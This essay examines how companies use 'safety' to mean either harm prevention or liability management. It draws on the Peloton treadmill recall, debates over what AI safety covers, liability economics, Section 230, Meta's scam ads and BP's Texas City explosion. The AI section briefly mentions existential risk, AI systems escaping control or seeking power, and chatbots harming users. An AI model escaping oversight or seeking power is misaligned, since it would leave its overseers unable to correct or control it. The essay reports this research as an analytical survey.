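# What companies mean by safety: harm prevention and liability management in advertising, online platforms and AI

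## Two things companies mean by safety

In everyday use, safety means freedom from danger or injury, but companies use the word more broadly. Manufacturers run product safety departments. Advertisers pay for "brand safety", which keeps their ads away from content that could damage their reputation. Online platforms employ "trust and safety" teams to deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content, and AI companies publish the results of safety tests when they release a model. Some of this work protects customers, workers or bystanders, some protects the company's money and reputation, and much of it does both.

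Harm prevention is action that lowers the chance or severity of injury or loss to people, whoever would have paid for it. Liability management is action that lowers a company's exposure, meaning the total legal, financial and reputational losses it expects from a harm, whether or not it reduces the harm itself. Exposure includes damages, fines, lost business and lost reputation, so "liability" here covers more than lawsuits. A boycott or a week of bad headlines adds to exposure just as a court judgment does. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. A company that buys insurance is managing its liability, and this need not leave anyone worse off.

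Outsiders rarely see a company's motives, but they can often tell from documents and dates whose losses it counts, what prompts it to act, and when it considers a problem solved. When a company is preventing harm, it counts the injured person's losses, treats evidence of a hazard as enough reason to act, and stops when the risk has fallen to a level that people can accept. When it is managing liability, it counts its own losses, acts in response to a threat to the company, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's letter, and stops when that threat has passed.

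### A warning and a recall

In spring 2021 the exercise company Peloton had to choose between warning customers about its Tread+ treadmill and recalling it. The rear of the machine could pull a small child underneath. In April the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which knew of 39 incidents, one of them fatal, urged families with small children to stop using it. Peloton (2021) answered that owners had "no reason to stop using the Tread+" as long as they followed the warnings and instructions. It pointed to an urgent reminder from March, in which its chief executive, John Foley, told owners to keep children and pets away and to store the removable safety key, without which the machine does not start. Its instructors were repeating the message in classes.

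Those reminders did address the harm to children, since a parent who followed them had a safer house. They also helped the company, because any further accident could then look like the customer's mistake. Peloton interpreted the evidence this way at the time, and took the video the regulator had published to show the hazard as proof of how important the company's instructions were.

The warning looks weaker if we ask when the problem is solved, because a company has finished warning people once it has delivered the message. CPSC advises designers to eliminate a risk if they can, guard against it if they cannot, and warn users only as a last resort. It also expects designers to allow for foreseeable misuse. Its staff believed that at least one Tread+ incident had happened while a parent was running, when the key has to be in the machine. Peloton's instructions covered that case by telling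 owners to keep children away at all times. The dispute was over whether a household with a toddler can follow such an instruction.

A recall does not depend on a parent's attention in the same way. On May 5 Peloton stopped selling the Tread+ and offered full refunds. By then CPSC (2021) put the number of incidents at more than 70. The company bore the cost, and Fortune (2021) reported that its shares closed down 15%. A recall is meant to solve the problem by getting the machines out of people's homes. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* puts reducing the hazard first among the results a recall should produce. Yet GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency judged recalls by a single number, the share of recalled units that had been refunded, replaced or repaired. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives that share as 65% across 865 closed cases, counting units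 still with manufacturers and shops as well as those in homes. The figure does not measure how many people the remaining units went on to hurt.

The dates are most useful for showing what triggered action. According to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), Peloton began receiving reports of the machine pulling things under its rear in December 2018, some involving injuries. The law required Peloton to tell the agency immediately, but by the time it did, there were more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under, with 13 injuries and the death of a child. Peloton paid $19,065,000 to settle the agency's charges. Its own account, that it notified the regulator within a day of learning of the death, is compatible with this. The death prompted a report when earlier injuries had not, and the recall came only after a public warning and weeks of negotiation.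 That sequence fits liability management better than harm prevention, though not perfectly, because a child's death is both the gravest harm and the gravest liability risk.

Some measures both prevent harm and limit a company's liability. When Peloton announced the recall, it was still working on changes to the hardware. A change that stops the machine from pulling a child underneath protects the child and spares the company a lawsuit. Robert Adler, then acting chairman of the CPSC, thought the recall agreement itself served the best interests of both Peloton and consumers. Many ordinary safety measures probably serve both aims, so examining them will not show which aim the company put first. That becomes clear only when the aims conflict, as they did in April 2021, when leaving the treadmills in use put children at risk and taking them back cost Peloton money.

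### The claim that safety has drifted

A common complaint about corporate safety is that it began as harm prevention and became liability management. The best-developed version comes from research on workplaces. In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, argued that since the 1970s safety has increasingly meant measurable accountability, with formal rules, specialist staff and managers who must account for their units' safety figures. The causes Dekker lists include regulation, outsourcing, new surveillance technology, and liability and insurance arrangements. In *Safety after neoliberalism* (2020), Dekker goes further and attacks the belief that firms can control complex risks through "documentation-based liability management".

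However, concern for workers and concern about lawsuits seem to have developed in the same offices, rather than one simply replacing the other. In *Employees* (2014), Dekker says that the growth of safety bureaucracy owes much to a moral commitment to stop hurting and killing people at work, and the paper on bureaucratization credits that growth with reducing harm. The original meaning of safety is also hardly in doubt in the workplaces Dekker writes about, since a mine or a building site can kill the people who work there. Applying his complaint to advertising, platforms or AI requires showing that "safety" in those industries once meant harm prevention. Two rival accounts cast doubt on that, for different reasons.

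### Widening

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has widened in AI. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how harm-related concepts expand over time to include milder cases (vertical creep) and new kinds of cases (horizontal creep). In Haslam's example, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" to mean intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later came to include single or unintended acts (vertical) and the conduct of adults at work and people online (horizontal).

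To show that the concept of safety has expanded, Fearnley and Habli start from its meaning in safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. In that field, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that differs between industries.

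Compared with that definition, the meaning of AI safety has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder harm. The new kinds are systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. The milder harm includes effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, where safety science had counted psychological harm only if it was severe. Fearnley and Habli think the technology is the main cause, because a chatbot that adapts to a lonely user can do kinds of damage that a braking system cannot.

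Broadening the concept of AI safety has both benefits and drawbacks. It pushes risk assessments beyond the technical parts of a system. It also makes developers specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. But the field has split into factions that disagree about what the concept should include. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present a general product improvement as an advance in safety.

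The account explains, without assuming that anyone became cynical, why "safety" in AI no longer sounds like accident prevention. It does not refute the drift claim. Creep changes which harms count as safety problems, while drift changes whose losses the company is trying to reduce, so both could happen together. For example, researchers who want safety tests to cover offensive language appeal to users' wellbeing, but an offensive reply also embarrasses the company that released the chatbot, so either creep or drift could explain the growth of that category.

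### Uses that never concerned the public

The other rival account holds that some corporate uses of "safety" were never about harm to the public, so their meaning did not drift. Brand safety is the obvious candidate, since by definition it concerns losses to the advertiser. On this view, listeners are mistaken in assuming that the word has its familiar meaning.

Singhal (2026) makes a version of this argument for AI. *The Conscience Fallacy* compares leading AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would oblige a developer to add safeguards, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety in standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values settle what is tolerable. Singhal argues that the frameworks look more like security, which means enforcing a policy that its owner has written. Much like the questions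 above, the comparison covers who sets the reference level, how much of the system the measure covers, and when the work is finished. For instance, Meta's framework commits the company to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, but Meta judges what is acceptable. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* makes the related complaint that AI developers treat a system as safe when it does what they intended, although what they intended can itself harm people.

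This evidence shows that the companies set the standards for safety, but not that those standards measure the companies' own losses. A safeguard that keeps a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is meant to protect the public, whoever wrote the threshold, and Singhal grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk. The "never about the public" account is therefore much stronger for brand safety than for AI.

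### What AI safety ought to cover

Both accounts describe how people use the word, while the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini ask how they should use it. Their paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, loss of privacy and economic harm then count on the same terms as terrorism or a system that escapes control. The definition still excludes some topics, including who may legitimately hold power and justice for people whom a system has already harmed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, has a similarly broad definition of safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment, and notes that the trust and safety field has struggled with the word too.

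Harding and Kirk-Giannini think two trends conflict with their proposal. One is defining AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which sidelines present harms. The other is treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether AI agents would seek power, or proposals for licensing. They also worry that developers could use the first definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

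They argue for the broad definition partly on the grounds that it would reduce harm more. They compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition, and find that the broad one does best. But they stipulate that this community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, which almost guarantees the result. The comparison doesn't show whether a broader label would make real laboratories and funders behave that way, which is an empirical question. The definition is also hard to apply to companies in particular, because it depends on what a project aims at, and the aim of a corporate safety measure is usually what is in dispute.

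Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cast doubt on the account of widening. They say that the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk, rather than to safety science. If so, existential risk was part of AI safety from the start. The history is mixed, though, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, was about accidents caused by the poor design of real systems. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that part of their comparison is between safety in general and AI safety in particular, so some of what they call creep is a difference between two fields rather than a change in either over time.

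### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Definitions are the easiest evidence to find. If the meaning of safety drifted in an industry, early documents should define it in terms of injury to people and later ones in terms of the company's losses. If the meaning widened, the definitions should include people throughout, and the list of harms should grow. If the public was never the concern, the company's losses should appear from the first document. However, a company can publish a generous definition without changing anything it does.

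Safety indicators, the numbers a company uses to represent safety, are harder to change. If drift had occurred, the company would have moved from counting hurt people to counting finished procedures or closed claims. If widening had occurred, it would have added measures of milder and newer harms while keeping the old ones. An indicator that had only ever tracked the company's exposure would support the third account. For a neglected harm, meaning one that is documented but missing from the company's own safety indicators, it matters whether the company used to count it and then stopped, or never counted it.

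The best evidence of a company's priorities is what it did when the two aims conflicted, but this evidence is also the scarcest. Peloton refused a recall in April 2021 and announced one 18 days later. That delay shows its priorities at the time, but not that they had changed. Showing a change would require finding that companies in the same industry bore the cost of protecting people in earlier conflicts but declined to in later ones. The surviving cases also underrepresent companies that put protection first, because when a company pays to remove a hazard before anyone gets hurt, there is usually no lawsuit, leak or penalty notice to find afterwards.

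## When liability makes companies prevent harm, and when it does not

A company that expects to pay for an injury has a financial reason to prevent it, even if its managers don't care about the person who would get hurt. Economists who study accident law start from this idea. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared letting victims sue after an accident with setting rules beforehand as ways for a government to control dangerous activities. He argued that the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

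The survey *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the basic model. A company spends x on care. Spending more lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to everyone is the spending on care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Some accidents still happen at that level because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

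If the company must pay h whenever it causes an accident, its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. Because this is the same as society's cost, a company that thinks only of money chooses the level of care that is best for society. Liability management and harm prevention then require the same level of care.

Most accident law uses the more lenient negligence rule, under which a company pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets that standard correctly, the company still takes the right amount of care, because taking less would make it liable for the full damages. But a court can judge only the care it can observe, which excludes, in Shavell's example, how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Negligence gives drivers no financial reason to take that kind of care, whereas strict liability does, because the injurer pays regardless of fault. Negligence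 also gives a careful company no financial reason to do less of a dangerous activity, since it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

The model changes when the company may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), q is the probability that a victim sues and y is the company's assets. The company's expected cost becomes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company takes less care than it should unless a suit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

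### A fault and three ways to handle it

Suppose a fault in a product will cause $10 million of harm and fixing it costs $4 million. If the company expects to pay for half the harm, leaving the fault costs it $5 million, so it makes the fix. It leaves the fault in place if it expects to pay for only 20%, or $2 million. The two options cost the same when the company expects to pay for 40% of the harm.

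In Shavell's model, the company can spend money only on care and takes the chance of a lawsuit as given. Real companies can also spend money to change that chance. Suppose the company that expects to pay for half the harm could instead spend $0.5 million on disclaimers and records. These would not fix the fault, but they would cut the company's expected share of the harm from 50% to 10%.

| Response | Company spends now | Company expects to pay out | Total cost to company | Harm to people |
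|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | $4m | $0 | $4m | $0 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $5m | $5m | $10m |
| Disclaimers and records | $0.5m | $1m | $1.5m | $10m |

The paperwork is now the cheapest choice, leaving the company $2.5 million better off than the fix would. The people the company harms lose $10 million and recover $1 million. The fix would become the cheapest again only if the company expected to pay for more than 35% of the harm even with the paperwork.

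Some disclaimers do prevent harm, such as warnings that people can follow, but the example covers only the kind that doesn't. Medicine probably provides a real case. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes doctors who order needless tests because the tests make malpractice suits less likely, while hospitals are unreliable about handwashing, which prevents a great deal of harm. Wentworth would make hospitals liable for any harm that happens in their care, so that following a procedure could not protect them from liability.

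Readers of the essay raised two objections that matter for companies generally. One was that a manufacturer can cheaply design against careless users but not against malicious ones, who adapt, and that a single malicious act could bankrupt the company. In Shavell's terms, the harm, h, would then exceed the company's assets, y. The other was that making one party pay for all the harm removes everyone else's reason to be careful. Shavell likewise concludes in his survey that if injurers always pay in full, victims have no financial reason to take care, unless the law denies compensation to careless victims.

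### What lowers the expected share

Companies can most easily avoid paying for harm when it is spread across many people, each of whom loses little. A company that overcharges a million customers by $10 each has done $10 million of harm, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $10. Class actions exist partly to pool such claims, but a company can often block them with contract terms that require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. Other terms cap the damages a customer can claim.

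Another obstacle is that some harm is hard to trace to its source. Shavell's main examples are health and environmental risks. A person who falls ill years after an exposure may not know which company was responsible, and even if they do, they still have to persuade a court. Many victims with good claims also never sue, because they are embarrassed, short of money, or dependent on the company for a job.

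Courts could in principle make up for victims who don't sue by raising damages in the cases that are brought. If one victim in five sues, making the company pay five times the harm in each case means that, on average, it pays for all the harm it causes. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can amount to a ban on useful products, but says this use of them might be an exception.

Regulation is the other remedy, since a safety rule applies whether or not anyone sues. But the regulator knows less about each company than the company does. In Shavell's model, it therefore has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Using both regulation and liability is usually best, because the rule sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies above it. When companies can avoid paying for most of the harm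 they cause, though, the threat is too weak to push any of them above the minimum, and prevention depends entirely on regulation.

### Section 230

A legal immunity can cut the share of the harm a company expects to pay for to almost nothing, without the company spending anything. The best-known example in the technology industry is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed by a post can sue its author, but generally not the platform.

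Section 230 weakened one incentive for online platforms to prevent harm by limiting their liability for what users post, but it also removed a legal reason not to moderate. In 1995 a New York court had held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's post partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded with Section 230, which also protects services that remove material in good faith.

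The protection has never covered federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking. It also covers only content that comes from someone else, so it fits poorly with text that a chatbot composes, which is an issue in the lawsuits over chatbots.

The main dispute in 2026 is over product design. Plaintiffs who say social media addicted them as children argue they are suing over features the companies built, not over what other users posted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost such a case in Los Angeles. It then told the judge that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In August, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let similar claims go ahead, according to MediaPost's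 *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

Also in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Meta in a case brought by California and other plaintiffs. It held that a platform cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230, but it did not decide whether the law covers the claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, put the number of addiction suits that could proceed at 2,400.

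Critics of the ruling mostly worry about other defendants. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), the law's real value was that it ended baseless cases as early as possible. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes the same point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, argues that small, well-run online communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats.

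Raising companies' exposure makes them prevent harm only when the extra cost depends on how much harm they do. The ruling raises exposure even for a service that has harmed nobody, because exposure includes legal fees. Meta can absorb the cost, but a forum run by volunteers may find it cheaper to delete lawful posts or close, which would reduce its legal risk without making anyone safer.

### Workers' compensation

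Workers' compensation is the best available test of the theory, because it raised the employer's expected share of the cost of accidents on a known date and deaths are hard to hide. Under the older US system, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. The employer could still win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that families of workers killed on the job received an average of about half a year's earnings under this system, counting the many families who got nothing.

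Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced negligence liability for workplace injuries with a system in which employers paid for nearly all injuries regardless of fault. An employer that had faced a small chance of a large payment after an accident was now almost certain to owe a moderate one. In most states, a death cost the employer or its insurer about two to eight years of the worker's earnings. Insurers also charged dangerous workplaces somewhat higher premiums, so accidents still cost employers something. The payments did not cover all the harm, since injured workers received at most two-thirds of their lost wages.

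In factories, the results mostly fit the theory. A study of 26 states from 1900 to 1940 found that deaths from machinery, excluding motor vehicles, fell under the new workers' compensation laws. A reanalysis with more controls found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Michael Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work, and estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Every state had a compensation law by then, so the estimate extrapolates from differences in benefits rather than comparing states with and without a law.

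In coal mining, by contrast, workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher rate of fatal accidents. Price Fishback found this in the 23 leading coal states between 1903 and 1930, after controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes. Laws that only weakened employers' legal defences were associated with a 20% higher rate, or one more death for every 965 men working an average year. A separate study put the increases at 19% and 25%. Fishback and Kantor cannot rule out that better reporting explains part of the rise.

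Their main explanation, which Wentworth's critics would expect, is that miners took more risks once the new system assured them compensation. Mining companies paid by the ton, so a miner earned more if he finished loading a car before propping up the roof. Under the old system, a miner injured after taking that risk would probably get little or nothing. Employers did add first-aid teams and safety training. But to prevent roof falls they would have had to hire many more supervisors to walk between workplaces deep underground, and that cost more than paying the claims. In a factory, by contrast, the owner could put a guard on a blade once, and a foreman could watch the whole floor.

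The mine owners behaved like the company that faces a $4 million fix and a $2 million bill. It is unclear whether supervision would have been worth its cost if they had paid the full value of the lives lost, because no state made them do so. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were not worse off, since they had chosen to trade safety for higher pay. That argument assumes the miners judged the danger correctly. The law failed as harm prevention in the coal mines, because more men died.

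### Scam ads at Meta

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects investigations that Reuters published in late 2025, based on internal Meta documents. In those documents, Meta's staff had estimated what the company earned from scam ads and what penalties for them might cost, a comparison much like the one in the worked example.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. Scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. According to a November 2024 document, scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, according to another document.

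Lost revenue corresponds to the $4 million fix. A company that weighed only $7 billion a year in lost revenue against $1 billion in fines would leave most of the ads running. This comparison leaves out the victims' losses and some of Meta's own, such as the users and honest advertisers whom scams drive away. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Because scammers write the ads, Section 230 gives Meta an argument against American victims who sue. That may be one reason the documents focus on governments.

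Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and that the spending went ahead. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

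Some of Meta's methods reduce harm while protecting revenue. It banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. The higher price makes scams less profitable, and Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. However, Meta also earns more from each scam ad it sells.

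Other limits are harder to reconcile with putting users first. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit. In 2022 staff concentrated on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams upset advertisers and public figures. Ordinary users' complaints carried less weight, and in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages.

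The plan that Meta executives took to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024 closely follows Shavell's logic. Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. Executives then set targets to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. So the prospect of penalties led Meta to plan for less harm, but mainly where they were likely. According to the November document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

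Meta's handling of advertisers in China, who target users abroad, is the clearest evidence that it could reduce banned ads. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue, more than $3 billion, came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. On either account, Meta had halved the share within months, so a lack of means does not explain the later rise.

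## How a duty to keep people safe turns into procedures and indicators

Even a company with every reason to prevent harm can lose track of it. Shavell models the company as a single decision-maker that knows how much care it is taking. In a real company, the people responsible for safety often work far from the danger, and a judge or an inspector sees even less of it. None of them can observe safety directly, because it is mostly the absence of accidents, but they can observe evidence of effort, such as a written policy, a training record or a completed checklist.

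Evidence of effort tends to replace safety as the goal through a series of sensible steps. Managers divide the duty to keep people safe into tasks. Staff record that they have done the tasks, and the company adds up the records to produce an indicator. It sets a target for the indicator and ties bonuses to it. An employee can then earn a bonus by improving the indicator, even if nobody is safer.

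### When the law does not say what to do

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how organisations turn a vague legal duty into procedures. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but gives them little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by writing policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. These became so common that people came to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

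A judge who asks only whether a grievance procedure exists can overlook the harm it is meant to prevent. An office that dismissed every complaint would pass that test. Since 1998 an employer has been able to defeat some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The "reasonable care" requirement should lead a court to examine how well the procedures work, but a court that accepts a written policy as sufficient proof of care does not do this.

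Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found from court opinions that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance inside organisations and then influenced what judges saw as compliance. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures and policies without examining them.

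That correlation does not prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who already favours the employer may cite its policy as one more reason, and some employers with good procedures probably do discriminate less. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

### When staff fear blame

An organisation can also lose sight of harm even when the courts are not involved. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, distinguished two kinds of risk in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). Primary risk is the danger that an organisation exists to control, and secondary risk is the danger to the organisation or its staff if something goes wrong. In his example, auditors' primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and their secondary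 risk is that they lose money and reputation when the error comes to light.

A company's secondary risk is close to what the first section called exposure, but Power's idea also applies to individuals. Governments and companies usually respond to a scandal by adding formal controls and reports. After the British doctor Harold Shipman murdered his patients, for instance, the problem became one of registering and monitoring doctors. Each new control creates a record of who did what. An employee who expects blame for skipping a form, but not for missing a hazard the form leaves out, has good reason to focus on the form. The organisation's decisions become easy to defend, but the people exposed to the primary risk may be no better off.

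Power's account of Shell shows how far the two risks can diverge. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea, which it had calculated was the least environmentally harmful option. But it had not explained this to the public, and a boycott cost it money. A manager could reasonably conclude that the least harmful option is sometimes the riskiest one for the company.

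Power partly accepts the objection that, if a company's main asset is its reputation, protecting that reputation is rational, and the primary and secondary risks may be the same. But individual employees still have much to lose from being blamed. This complicates the previous section's argument, because making a company pay for harm doesn't necessarily change what its employees are afraid of. Power's remedy, which *Is risk management dangerous?* endorses, is more tolerance for honest and reasonable decisions that prove wrong.

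The evidence for a general shift towards secondary risk is thin. Power noticed the shift partly by going through twenty years of accountancy magazines, and called his observations from that review "impressionistic". The examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much effort organisations have moved from one kind of risk to the other.

### When safety becomes a job of its own

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) trace one source of the problem to safety departments. They define "safety work" as activity done primarily to manage safety, and "the safety of work" as the prevention of injury. Safety work may prevent injuries, but they argue that it is primarily a performance and also serves other purposes.

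The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists four kinds of safety work from a scheme it criticises. Social work affirms that the organisation values safety, and demonstrated work proves it to outsiders. Administrative work means setting and following rules. Physical work changes the workplace itself, for example by putting a guard on a machine. The post argues that safety is helping people to deal with risk, and that the scheme leaves this out.

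A department can be busy with the first three kinds of work while a machine still has no guard. This can happen without anyone being cynical. Managers want reassurance, clients want certificates, and the safety staff can supply both. When the department judges a task by whether it is finished, it stops considering whether the task prevents injuries.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety staff and found that they concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social tasks. Physical changes were harder to make, and line managers' objectives took priority over safety advice. The staff often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. A field study like this can show how the problem arises, but it does not show how common the problem is or that the tasks were useless. In notes to a podcast about the paper, listed on My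 Podcast Data, its authors say they are fairly sure that much safety work has some effect, "but we don't know which bits".

### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made components for high-octane gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling when the liquid had reached 158 feet. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

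The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour caught fire, most likely from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum beneath the stack. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record.

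The injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was genuine. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. The rate was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, and BP counted a death as one injury. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, yet BP raised the site's bonuses. Senior refining executives considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved.

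People closer to the equipment were worried. In late 2004 the consultants Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants gave an explanation close to Power's, that an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the consequences of putting off maintenance might not appear until someone else was in charge. A plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

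Much of the safety paperwork was complete. Staff had checked off the review of where to put the trailers without a significant analysis of the hazards. They had recorded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, and had certified an outdated startup procedure as current.

### What the injury rate could not show

After the explosion, BP followed the Chemical Safety Board's advice and set up an expert panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the accident.

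The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly improved personal safety and mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. But explosions are so rare that in a normal year they add nothing to the injury rate, which therefore measures how well a company controls minor hazards.

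Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. A campaign against falls cuts the injuries to 15, so the rate drops to 0.75. Meanwhile, worn equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 a year to 0.75. Yet in 19 years out of 20 there is no explosion, and the only change managers see is a 25% drop in the injury rate.

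The Baker panel doubted that BP was unusual, since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, required companies to track only injury rates. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates, so a low rate made a visit less likely. BP's own audits mainly checked that the management systems required by law were in place and did not seem to test whether those systems kept people safe, which is much the same mistake Edelman's judges made.

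Before Texas City, three accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 had already led the company to acknowledge that injury figures could create a false sense of security. Yet injury figures were still being celebrated in 2010. On the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, officials from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time injuries, Insurance Journal reported.

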